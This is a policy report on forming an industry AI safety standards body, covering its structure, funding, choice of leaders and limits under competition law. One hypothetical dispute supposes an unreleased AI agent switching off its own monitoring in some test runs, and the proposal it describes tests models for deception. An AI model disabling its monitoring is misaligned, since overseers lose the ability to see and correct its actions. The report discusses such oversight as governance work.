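Hassabis came up with the idea for SAFA and spent months quietly building support for a standards body among officials and other developers before he published it. During that time, in June 2026, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only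 to government-vetted partners at first, to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

On 14 July, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States establish a standards body. Its model would be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers with money from the industry and under the oversight of a federal agency. The proposal works in stages:

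1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
2. Developers of these models voluntarily hand them over for review up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. At first, the body develops its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it builds its own and keeps them secret, so that companies can't train their models to pass them.
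4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for releasing a frontier model in the US market.

Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. He expected most of the money to come from industry, and said it would have to be substantial to attract top researchers and pay for computing power. The FMF's $3 million a year would cover little of that.

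The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, TechCentral reports. Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the legal power to block unsafe models. So the leading developers agreed at this point that the government should be involved, and differed mainly over who should hold the authority.

The draft executive order for a public-private regulator then stalled, leaving the government without a role. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By 24 September they were planning to create one without government oversight. Like FINRA, SAFA would still be a private body that sets rules for its industry, but no agency would oversee it and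 no law would require developers to pass its tests.

Its planned work is mostly about standards. 李 lists rules for reporting incidents, a system for qualifying auditors, support for third-party testing before release, and rules on how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made. The last could matter a good deal, because companies often promise things like "rigorous testing", and outsiders can't tell whether they have kept that promise until someone defines the term.

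The planners disagree about whether SAFA should also test models itself. Those in favor doubt that CAISI, the government's testing center, can keep up. Another argument for testing is that people who run tests quickly learn which ones don't work, while a body that only writes standards may take years to notice. But testing is expensive and could duplicate CAISI's work. It would also require a body set up by three developers to judge its founders' models, and perhaps later those of their competitors. As a compromise, SAFA could define the tests and approve independent auditors to run them.

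This decision largely determines whether SAFA needs to be a new organisation. If it only writes standards, the FMF, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all helped to found, could do much of the same work. 李 describes SAFA as an attempt to build a body with more power to act, which could take part directly in testing. Turning the FMF into such a body would presumably require the consent of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which may be one reason to create a new organisation instead.

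On 28 September 2026, SAFA was still a plan. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 and were still considering candidates to lead it. Stan added that her outlet, TNW, had not independently verified the report. Any claim that SAFA has since launched should rest on a statement from one of the companies or reporting by an established outlet.

### Who appoints, who pays and who can leave

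The table compares the possible forms, with the FMF and Hassabis's proposal as two versions of a separate organisation. The entries for a lead member are partly inferred from how such networks usually work.

| | Members together | One lead member | FMF | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board? | No separate board; every member takes part | No board needed; the leader decides | Members, which are all represented on it | Not specified, but most seats would go to independent people |
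| Who pays? | Members cover their own costs | The leader, sometimes with contributions or grants | Members, through fees | Mostly industry |
| Who may join? | Anyone the members accept | Anyone the leader accepts | Companies that meet the three criteria | Any developer whose model meets the benchmarks |
| Who can leave? | Any member | Any member | Any member, after committing to at least three years of funding | Anyone at first; later, only by staying out of the US market |

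SAFA's planners had not settled the membership rules by late September, nor had they published rules on the other three points.

Independent directors are valuable because they don't work for a company whose product is under review. But they have little independence if developers choose them and can decline to reappoint them. In his essay, Hassabis asks only for a board that "includes" independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. He promised an independent majority in an interview with Axios, but he doesn't say in either place who would select the directors. The founders should settle that in the founding agreement before they fix the number of seats.

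Funding is harder to get right, because the fair way to share costs can make the body depend heavily on one company. In the worked example in the previous section, the largest company paid 6 of the total cost of 9. If it left, the body would lose two thirds of its income, whereas a body with six equal payers would lose a sixth if one of them left. Staff would know this when they tested the largest company's next model, and it could make them reluctant to report problems.

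The FMF's three-year commitment is a partial remedy. A convener could also ask the largest member to pay for all three years in advance, so that a threat to leave wouldn't put the current year's salaries at risk. Members' commitments could also end in different years. Donors outside the industry, like those behind the AI Safety Fund, would reduce the dependence on any one company, though judging by the fund's $12 million, they would probably cover only a small part of the cost of large-scale testing.

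Only the later stage of Hassabis's proposal would create legal consequences for a company that leaves. Under the other arrangements, a company that expects a bad result can leave before the test. A membership contract could discourage this by requiring six months' notice and obliging the company to finish any test already under way.

### Whether the threshold shuts out smaller developers

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails. He objects to which companies get a say in drafting the rules and who benefits from them.

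Membership rules can shut out a small company even if nobody intends it. Three years of fees that are a minor expense for Google may be a serious one for a start-up. A small company may also lack the staff to document a safety review process or arrange outside evaluations, even if its models are no more dangerous than anyone else's.

Review before release matters more for open-weight models, whose parameters are published, because their developers can't recall downloaded copies if a problem is found later, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can change or withdraw it. A failed review is also a bigger setback for open-weight developers, because they can't release a model and tighten its safeguards afterwards.

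Hassabis replies that the rules would apply only to models that meet the benchmarks. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt, and any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a model that qualifies. The same rules could cover open and closed models from any country, so open-weight developers wouldn't face a special burden. He also told Axios that companies would value the label as a mark of prestige.

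This answers the complaint about cost well, but the complaint about participation less well. A developer that is exempt today may cross the threshold next year and have to pass tests that its larger rivals helped to write. Seats for open-source representatives would help if the developers concerned could choose who fills them. SAFA's reported plan is open to the same criticism, because SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation while many open-model developers stay outside the first round.

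How a body defines its membership threshold also affects safety. The FMF counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This is fairly generous, since a developer less than a year behind the leaders can qualify. But the threshold rises as the leaders improve. A new model that only equals last year's best falls below it, even if last year's best could help someone make a biological weapon.

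That does little harm when the definition decides who may attend workshops, but it would be a serious flaw in a rule about which models to test. Hassabis warned in July that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could appear in open-source models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. He also wants to update the benchmarks regularly to keep pace with progress. If updating means raising the thresholds, the models he is worried about could become exempt just as they become dangerous. A better rule would require testing for any model that reaches a fixed level of dangerous capability, however it ranks against the newest systems.

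Chinese developers would be harder to include. TechCentral points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how a body based in the United States would get companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI to submit their models. Barring an untested model from the US market would put pressure on a company that sells there, but much less on one that gives its model away. And Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to the technology.

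Some industry bodies include a wide range of companies. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, announced in February that it had 146 members in tiers such as Gold and Silver, including the Chinese company Huawei. It doesn't judge whether its members' models are safe, so joining carries less risk. An evaluation body could still use membership tiers, including a low-cost one that lets smaller developers comment on draft tests and elect a board member, but doesn't give them access to confidential results about other companies' models.

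Adding members would eventually change how the body has to work. Provan and Kenis expect growing networks to move from governing themselves to being run by a separate organisation, and seldom to move back, because a formal organisation with its own staff is hard to undo. Three developers could sensibly begin with one joint test that they manage themselves. They should agree at the start on what will trigger the move to a separate organisation, such as the arrival of a sixth member or the first test of an outsider's model, and on a date for revisiting the founding rules with companies that joined later.

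## Choosing who leads

Once the founders have chosen a form, they need people to call the companies together, chair the meetings, and manage the daily work. Ansell and Gash (2012), in *Stewards, Mediators, and Catalysts*, cite the leadership scholars Crosby and Bryson, who distinguish between sponsors, who lend authority and resources from behind the scenes, and champions, who move the work forward day by day. One person can rarely do both jobs well, and neither a sponsor nor a champion can give orders to companies that are free to leave.

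### How much authority the members give up

Companies can negotiate without help, but the literature that Ansell and Gash reviewed for their 2008 article overwhelmingly favors having someone to bring the parties together. They summarise three kinds of help from a 1987 book by Susskind and Cruikshank, in order of how far the helper intervenes:

- **Facilitation.** The facilitator looks after the process and stays out of the substance. Members give up some control over procedure, such as who speaks when, but nothing else.
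- **Mediation.** If the parties can't find a deal that benefits all of them, a mediator gets involved in the details and suggests options. Members still decide, but they no longer fully control what is on the table. If the mediator meets them separately, they also have to trust that person with things their rivals don't know.
- **Non-binding arbitration.** If mediation fails too, the third party writes a solution. Any member can refuse it, but would then have to explain why it rejected a proposal from someone it had accepted as fair.

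Suppose members disagree about how often to repeat each task in a test. The largest company wants 1,000 runs and a small one can afford 100. A facilitator would make sure the small company sees the cost estimates in advance and has time to respond. A mediator might suggest that everyone do 100 runs and continue to 1,000 only if a failure occurs. An arbitrator might set the number at 550, halfway between the two.

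Both compromises make the test worse, though they sound fair. If a model fails once in 500 runs on average, and the runs are independent, 100 runs will miss the problem 82 per cent of the time, and the mediator's plan would stop there. The chance of missing it is 33 per cent with 550 runs and 14 per cent with 1,000. Anyone who goes beyond facilitation therefore needs enough technical knowledge to see how a compromise weakens a test, or an adviser who has it.

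The members should agree in advance on when to move from one kind of help to the next. For example, any member could call for mediation after two failed meetings, and the mediator could write a proposal if there was still no deal two weeks later. Otherwise a company that benefits from delay, perhaps because it is about to launch a product, can refuse the next step.

### Outsiders and insiders

A neutral facilitator comes from outside the group and has no stake in the outcome. Facilitators tend to have better training in negotiation and find it easier to show that they are impartial, but they have little influence over the members. An organic leader comes from within the group, knows the subject and the people, and often has ties to several factions. Organic leaders may prefer a particular result and may struggle to convince everyone that they are fair, but Ansell and Gash think they generally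 care most about making the collaboration work.

The 2012 article by Ansell and Gash describes a case in Georgia that combined the two. A respected lawyer and Republican member of the state's House of Representatives convened talks on health care reform. He invited colleagues from other parties, chose a neutral venue and kept attending the meetings. Law professors from Georgia State University ran the discussions. They had no training as facilitators, but they gave everyone the same information and the same chance to comment on drafts, so participants didn't suspect back-room deals. The professors probably couldn't have launched the talks themselves, and a party politician would have found it harder to run them.

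An insider did much worse in Australia's Wombat Forest, where the government wanted local people to help manage the forest. It appointed a man who had campaigned for sustainable logging there for years and had lobbied for the scheme. He knew the forest and had good contacts, but some participants opposed him from the start because of his views. Meetings often turned into screaming matches, and the chairperson and the government department made little effort to intervene. Ansell and Gash suggest that a neutral facilitator might have made more progress, but add that even the most skilful mediator might have failed because the conflict predated the scheme.

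In 2008, Ansell and Gash made two propositions about which kind of leader to choose. If conflict is high and trust is low, but power is relatively equal and the parties have an incentive to take part, collaboration can succeed with an honest broker whom they accept and trust, possibly a professional mediator. If power is more unequal, or incentives are weak or uneven, collaboration is more likely to succeed with a strong organic leader whom the parties already respect and trust.

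Evenly matched opponents mainly need someone to keep the process fair. In an unequal group, the leader also has to keep reluctant members at the table and help weaker ones, and an outsider often lacks the influence to do that. But a leader who helps the weaker members may no longer look impartial to the stronger ones, who therefore need to trust the leader from the start. Ansell and Gash warn that leaders with both influence and trust aren't always available, and that a lack of them may seriously limit what collaboration can achieve.

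Whether AI developers should be led by an insider or an outsider depends on who is in the group. The three companies planning SAFA are all strong enough to refuse a bad deal, and all want the body to exist, so a trusted outsider could probably lead them. If Meta, xAI and several small developers joined, the members' power and incentives would be much less equal, and the group would need an insider everyone trusted.

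That person will be hard to find. Hassabis built support for a standards body, and The National reports that he stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August 2026 and plans to spend more time on policy, but he is still chair of Google DeepMind. Zuckerberg brought companies together around the White House accord, but he runs Meta. A better choice may be someone who knows the field well and has never run a developer, such as the founder of a testing organisation or an academic who has worked with several companies. If three companies appoint the first chair, they could require that person to seek the approval of members who join later.

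### Stewards, mediators and catalysts

In their 2012 article, Ansell and Gash divide a collaborative leader's work into three roles and expect outsiders and insiders to be good at different parts of it.

| Role | What the leader does | Likely strength of an outsider | Likely strength of an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward | Sets up the process and protects its integrity | Establishing ground rules | Using a good reputation to bring people together |
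| Mediator | Settles conflicts and looks after relationships | Negotiating skill and visible impartiality | Knowing the subject and moving stuck talks forward |
| Catalyst | Finds opportunities to create value and gets members to pursue them | Ansell and Gash expect outsiders to do this less often | Spotting opportunities and persuading people |

The article combines a review of earlier research with interviews that Ansell and Gash held in August 2011 with ten people who led or worked with American Workforce Investment Boards. A 1998 law had created these boards to bring employers, unions, colleges and local officials together to run job training. According to the interviews, one urban county usually received most of the money in its region, so its leaders sometimes let another county manage a joint project. The largest AI developer could similarly let a smaller member lead the first joint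 test.

The evidence is thin, however. Ansell and Gash found their interviewees through people involved in a government-funded project on workforce leadership, so they probably spoke to leaders unusually interested in the subject. These leaders described their own work, and there was no comparison group of boards with a different kind of leader. Unlike AI developers, the boards also had a legal duty to collaborate. Ansell and Gash acknowledge that the roles overlap in practice, that people tend to give leaders too much credit or blame, and that the interviews are "hardly conclusive" about when catalysts matter most. The three roles are a useful list of things somebody has to do, but they don't predict which leader will succeed.

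A hypothetical dispute shows how the roles differ. Four developers run a joint test and find that one company's unreleased agent switched off its own monitoring in 6 of 400 runs. The company plans to launch the agent in two weeks. It blames a fault in the test and wants to keep the result private until after the launch. Two competitors want to publish immediately, and one of them plans to release a rival product that month.

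A steward would first check whether the founding agreement has a rule for when to publish. If it does, the steward would apply it and send every member the same files at the same time. If there is no rule, the members will struggle to write a fair one now, because they all know whom it would hurt. The steward could still ask them to adopt one that covers this result and all future ones.

A mediator would talk to each company separately. The company under scrutiny may mainly fear a headline it has no chance to answer. A competitor may worry about being blamed for keeping quiet if the agent later causes harm. The mediator could suggest rerunning the test within five days while engineers from other members watch, then publishing the result with the company's reply.

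A catalyst would ask whether the other three developers have tried the same test on their own agents. If all four ran it and published together, the result would be harder to use against one company, and the companies might discover that they share the problem. They are more likely to agree if someone whose technical judgment they respect suggests it.

These roles can also conflict. A mediator wants an agreement, and all four companies might agree to publish after the launch. The agent's first users, who would bear the risk, take no part in the negotiations. The founders should therefore decide in advance what members can't bargain over, such as whether a serious finding comes out before launch. The steward then has to defend that rule, even if the same person is also the mediator and could get a deal faster by giving way.

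### The search for SAFA's leaders

On 24 September 2026, The Information reported on the people whom SAFA's planners had discussed for senior positions. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* sorts the names by role:

- **Chief executive:** Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House's science office under President Biden.
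- **Chair:** Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist.
- **Scientific advisers:** Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the AI research non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

None of these people had been appointed. 李 adds that the planners hadn't formally approached some of the people on the list, and that it was unclear whether all of them were still under consideration. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached both Krishnan and Prabhakar. Both accounts rely on The Information, and they are compatible because the people who hadn't been formally approached could be among the other four.

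The two possible chief executives know Washington well, and neither comes from one of the three companies. That makes sense if the planners want government support later, which Asianet Newsable reports some company representatives still hope for. But a chief executive with close ties to one administration may lose influence under the next. The members also can't tell from government experience whether someone can run a negotiation between rivals or recognize a badly designed test.

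Rice would bring diplomatic experience and public stature, which suit the steward role and would help persuade chief executives to meet. Friedberg would bring knowledge of business. The members would need to know about the holdings of any investor they considered, including those held through funds, in AI developers, their suppliers and companies that depend on them.

The possible scientific advisers come closest to organic leaders because they know the field from the inside, but they also show how hard it is to find an insider without a conflict of interest. If SAFA decides who is qualified to audit developers, Barnes might have to advise on rules that affect METR (the section on making results believable covers this kind of conflict). Christiano would advise a body that OpenAI helped to found while sitting on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He could step aside whenever SAFA discussed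 OpenAI, but because SAFA has three founding companies, he would miss about a third of the decisions about a single company and two of the three possible pairwise comparisons.

Splitting the work between a prominent chair, a full-time chief executive and technical advisers is sensible and resembles what happened in Georgia. The bigger weakness is that three developers are choosing the leaders. Ansell and Gash argue that an unequal group needs a leader whom the various parties trust at the outset, and here those parties include companies that join later. Before making anyone an offer, the planners could easily test this by asking Meta, Cohere and a few developers of open models which candidates they could accept.

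### King Charles and the Ditchley Foundation

King Charles III brought AI companies together in 2026 although he has no position in the industry, no technical expertise and no power to regulate it. Stan (2026) reports in *We will not lose control of our destiny* that about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers met at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sent people. NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026) lists Huang, Hassabis, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti among the guests, and adds that Buckingham Palace confirmed China was represented.

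The King invited the guests and opened the event. According to Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), he planned to meet the participants beforehand but not to join their discussions. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs discussions on international questions, facilitated the discussions and continued to do so in confidence over the following weeks. On 4 December the King hosted the launch of ten principles at Buckingham Palace.

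Ansell and Gash think that insiders are better at convening because they have a reputation to lend. The King's success in convening the meeting is a partial exception, because his reputation came from outside the field. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, quoted in Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), credits the cachet of the palace and Britain's position as a country that has a voice in AI but doesn't lead the field as the United States and China do. Ditchley's director, James Arroyo, says in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) that the gathering depended on the King's "unique convening power", though Arroyo has an interest in praising his host.

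King Charles didn't favor any of the companies, but he did take a position on AI's risks. According to Stan (2026), in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*, a royal official had said in advance that the King wouldn't offer his own views. Nine days later, the King told the guests that AI carried existential dangers and that people needed sufficient means of control. This doesn't seem to have driven anyone away, so a convener can probably hold a view on safety as long as that view doesn't favor one member's product.

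Besides facilitating the meeting, Ditchley drafted a charter beforehand, according to LBC's *King to ask industry leaders how AI can be developed*. A draft saves time, but whoever writes it influences which issues people discuss. An outsider with no model to sell is a good choice to draft general principles. For a testing standard, the facilitator would need technical help, and could ask two members with different interests to write competing drafts.

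The group went from its first meeting to the principles in eleven weeks, which is fairly quick given how varied it was. But the principles require little of the companies. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", and for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms proportionately. IT-Online notes that they don't aim to prescribe a regulatory system. No executive publicly committed to any changes in September, and a company could probably endorse all ten principles without letting anyone else test its models.

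Attendance was also uneven. The National lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at the December launch, but not Meta or xAI. Anthropic sent its head of global affairs in September and a regional policy leader in December. This is weak evidence of declining interest, because a company might well send someone more junior to a ceremony once the text is finished. Sending someone more junior in the middle of negotiations would be more worrying.

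The founders of an evaluation body could borrow this arrangement for their first meeting. A prestigious outsider invites the companies, including those that distrust the founders, and a separate facilitator runs the talks. Once the group has to judge test results, it needs a leader who can follow the technical arguments and attend every meeting.

### Whether anyone paid by the members can be neutral

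A critic might reply that none of this matters much if the member companies pay the leader's salary, because the leader may not want to anger them and they can choose someone agreeable. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI, and the leader's dependence on the companies is one reason to agree with him.

Payment alone doesn't make a person biased towards one party. In commercial disputes, the two sides often split a mediator's fee, so the fee gives the mediator no reason to favor either side. Developers could fund a shared evaluation body the same way, but this protection would weaken if the largest company paid most of the costs.

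Equal payments help make a leader neutral between the members, but not independent of them as a group. In the dispute over the agent, all four developers might prefer to publish after the launch, and each would then put the same pressure on a leader they paid equally. This lack of independence matters little if the body only passes incident reports between members, but a great deal if it publishes results, certifies auditors or punishes breaches, because outsiders then rely on its judgment.

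The chair of a publicly funded body can still have a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, when Anthropic gave him a senior job, and he intended to keep both positions. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* of 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having a person step aside from particular decisions. Clifford had quit as chair by 7 September, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). The conflict came from his new employer, so a rule about who paid for his work as chair wouldn't have prevented it.

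The critic is therefore right that a body which judges its members needs more than a leader of good character. Five remedies are available, each for a different source of pressure.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A single fixed term | Hope of reappointment | The leader may start looking for the next job |
| Appointment by outsiders | The founders' wish for someone agreeable | The appointing panel may have interests too, or know little about AI |
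| Pooled or endowed funding | Threats by one company to stop paying | Pooled money still comes from the members, and an endowment is expensive |
| Disclosure of financial and personal ties | Hidden conflicts | The conflicts themselves |
| A bar on later employment | Hope of a job with a member | Fewer good candidates will apply |

A fixed term works best if the leader can't serve a second one and can be dismissed by the members only for listed reasons, such as leaking confidential data. The leader can still resign before the term ends. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Chris Fall left CAISI in July 2026 without a permanent successor in place. A shared body should therefore have a deputy who already has access to the models and the trust of the members.

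An outside panel of people from scientific academies and consumer groups could appoint the leader, or a public authority could, as with the independent chairs of the European Union's code of practice for AI. The members still have to accept the result, since a broker they distrust is of little use. To help with this, each member could strike one name from the panel's list. With six members, a list of seven always leaves at least one candidate, and no company can insist on its favorite. The panel should list only people it would be happy to see appointed, because the members may well strike the strictest ones.

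Under pooled funding, members commit to paying into a common account for several years. An endowment goes further, because the body lives on the returns from money it already has. At a spending rate of 4 per cent a year, an office costing $1 million annually would need an endowment of $25 million, and a body with the FMF's 2025 revenue of $3 million would need $75 million. Large-scale testing would cost far more. It may therefore be best to endow only the offices of the chair and chief executive, and to pay for testing from members' fees.

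Every body should require its leaders to disclose conflicts of interest, since this takes little effort. It also needs a rule for what happens next, because a disclosure that changes nothing mostly protects the person who made it. For example, a leader who discloses shares in a member company might have to sell them before taking office.

A bar on later employment is probably the hardest remedy to get right. Developers can offer far more money than a non-profit, and a two-year ban could deter the people who understand the models. The body could compensate by paying the leader for part of that time. Members might also promise not to hire the leader, but hiring agreements between competitors can breach competition law, so a lawyer should check the wording first.

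For a confidential exchange of incident reports, disclosure and roughly equal payments are probably enough. A body that publishes results or certifies auditors should also, from the start, have its leader appointed by outsiders for a single term. These rules impose little burden, and the founders will find them harder to introduce once they have a leader they like.

### A checklist for judging a candidate

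The people choosing a leader can use these questions for a chair or a chief executive, though a chair needs less technical knowledge if the chief executive has it:

1. **Which job is this person for?** Write down which of the five jobs the body will do, from sharing incidents to punishing breaches, and judge the candidate against those.
2. **Would the weakest member accept the candidate?** Ask the smallest companies first and in private, then ask developers that might join later.
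3. **What ties does the candidate have to members?** Include shares, investment funds, board seats, research grants, job offers and close relatives.
4. **How often would the candidate have to step aside?** Count the decisions expected in the first year. If it would be more than about one in five, consider a different role or a different person.
5. **Can the candidate spot a bad technical compromise?** Describe the choice between 100 and 1,000 runs and ask what the cheaper option would miss.
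6. **Has the candidate ever refused a powerful sponsor?** Ask for an example, then talk to someone who was on the other side.
7. **Who will run the difficult meetings?** If the candidate has never led talks between rivals, hire a facilitator as well.
8. **How much time does the candidate have?** A famous chair who attends twice a year can help to convene the members, but can't settle a dispute two weeks before a launch.
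9. **Would the candidate still be useful after a change of government?** This matters most for people whose main strength is access to the current one.
10. **Who can dismiss the candidate, and for what reasons?** Be wary of someone who doesn't ask about this before accepting.

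## Staying within competition law

Rival developers take a legal risk just by meeting to discuss testing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade, and an informal understanding can count as an agreement. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work, but companies can't be sure in advance. Jointly delaying a dangerous model might prevent the most harm, but it is also the step most likely to break the law.

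### How courts judge an agreement

Courts usually apply one of two tests. Under the per se rule, certain agreements are illegal whatever the companies' reasons, because such agreements almost always harm customers. This rule normally covers agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Under the rule of reason, which covers most cases, a court studies the agreement's effects and decides whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

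Courts may not be able to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, argues an antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The expert cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Members should therefore be ready to explain how a joint test helps competition, for example by making testing cheaper or letting customers compare models. This could be a stronger defence in court than preventing a disaster, even though preventing a disaster may be the better reason for the test.

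The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general, customers and rivals can sue too. Private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses.

### Four ways talks about testing can go wrong

Of the four concerns that Felstead discusses, limits on output matter most for a testing body. If two developers agree to hold back their next models until both pass a biology test, customers have to wait longer for new products. Felstead examines a proposal by Alaga and Schuett under which one model's failure leads every developer to pause similar work. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

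- If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk, even if public pressure pushes them all the same way.
- If they sign a contract to pause together, a court may well condemn it under the per se rule.
- If each signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when any developer's model fails, the effect is similar. An independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
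- If a law requires the pause, complying with it doesn't violate antitrust law.

SAFA plans to qualify auditors, so it should keep promises to pause out of their contracts unless it has legal protection.

Price fixing is easier to avoid. If two developers agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both could afford more testing, the agreement would probably still be illegal. Members can share the cost of a joint test, but they shouldn't discuss how to recover it from customers.

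Companies divide a market when each agrees to leave part of it to the others. For example, one developer might sell only to businesses and another only to consumers, so that each has fewer dangers to test for. Dividing the testing work should carry much less legal risk, with one company writing the cybersecurity test and another the biology test, as long as both remain free to sell to anyone.

The remaining concern is the exchange of sensitive information, such as future prices, product plans and customer data, which can help rivals coordinate even without an agreement. If a company asks the body to test an unreleased model by 3 March, the other members can guess that it will launch soon afterwards. They may then hurry their own release or decide they have time to spare. Felstead adds that access to an unreleased model could also reveal sensitive information, so deleting dates from the paperwork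 isn't enough.

### Sorting activities by risk

| Activity | Main danger | Risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Revealing plans for future products | Low | Share the test without schedules or product details |
| Sharing incidents | Revealing customers or unreleased products | Low to moderate | Describe only the fault, the harm and the fix |
| Agreeing on a common standard | Shutting out rivals | Moderate | Let outsiders comment, and give a technical reason for each threshold |
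| Agreeing to delay a release | Limiting output | High | Get legal protection first, or let each company decide alone |

These ratings are a rough guide based on Felstead's analysis, and they can change with the details. For example, a standard that forbids releasing a model until it passes could be as risky as an agreement to delay release.

Standards are hard to judge because, as aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether and when a competitor's model can clear it. A threshold that only the founders' models pass would be hard to defend, even if the founders chose it honestly.

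Sharing some findings only with members would discourage companies from leaving, but it carries a similar risk. A small developer could accuse members of a boycott if customers demand that models pass a test and the developer can't pass it without findings that members refuse to share. The body could sell those findings to outsiders at a reasonable price, or admit any company that meets published criteria. Either option would weaken the accusation and still give members a reason to pay.

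### The waiver dispute of September 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that the US government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI didn't need one to work on safety with Anthropic and Google. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared this work to safety cooperation between airlines. The two positions are compatible because, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, the companies' talks seemed to concern safety rather than an agreement to slow down, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate their pace.

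FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking on the same day as Lehane, said he suspected the companies of "moat digging", but that this was his personal opinion. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying they wanted "barriers to entry" to protect themselves from challengers.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he also said the administration was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, as saying legitimate safety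 work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

Officials from two administrations see room for joint safety work under existing law. That is encouraging for a body that shares test methods, but it doesn't settle whether members could agree to delay a release. Others could also still sue, whatever officials say in a speech.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down. They built the complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Felstead notes that courts have rejected tacit coordination as a violation of Section 1, so the plaintiffs will need more evidence if the companies merely reached the same view separately. Still, executives should be careful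 about announcing that a plan needs a waiver and then going ahead without one.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Most experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One worried about industries' long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

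The FTC has also opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel testimony and documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), so members should assume that an investigator may read their minutes.

### Legal routes and their limits

In 2000 the two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed to be lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less, and another covered joint research that had at least three independent rivals. The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they said the guidelines "no longer provide reliable guidance" and advised companies to consult statutes and case law instead.

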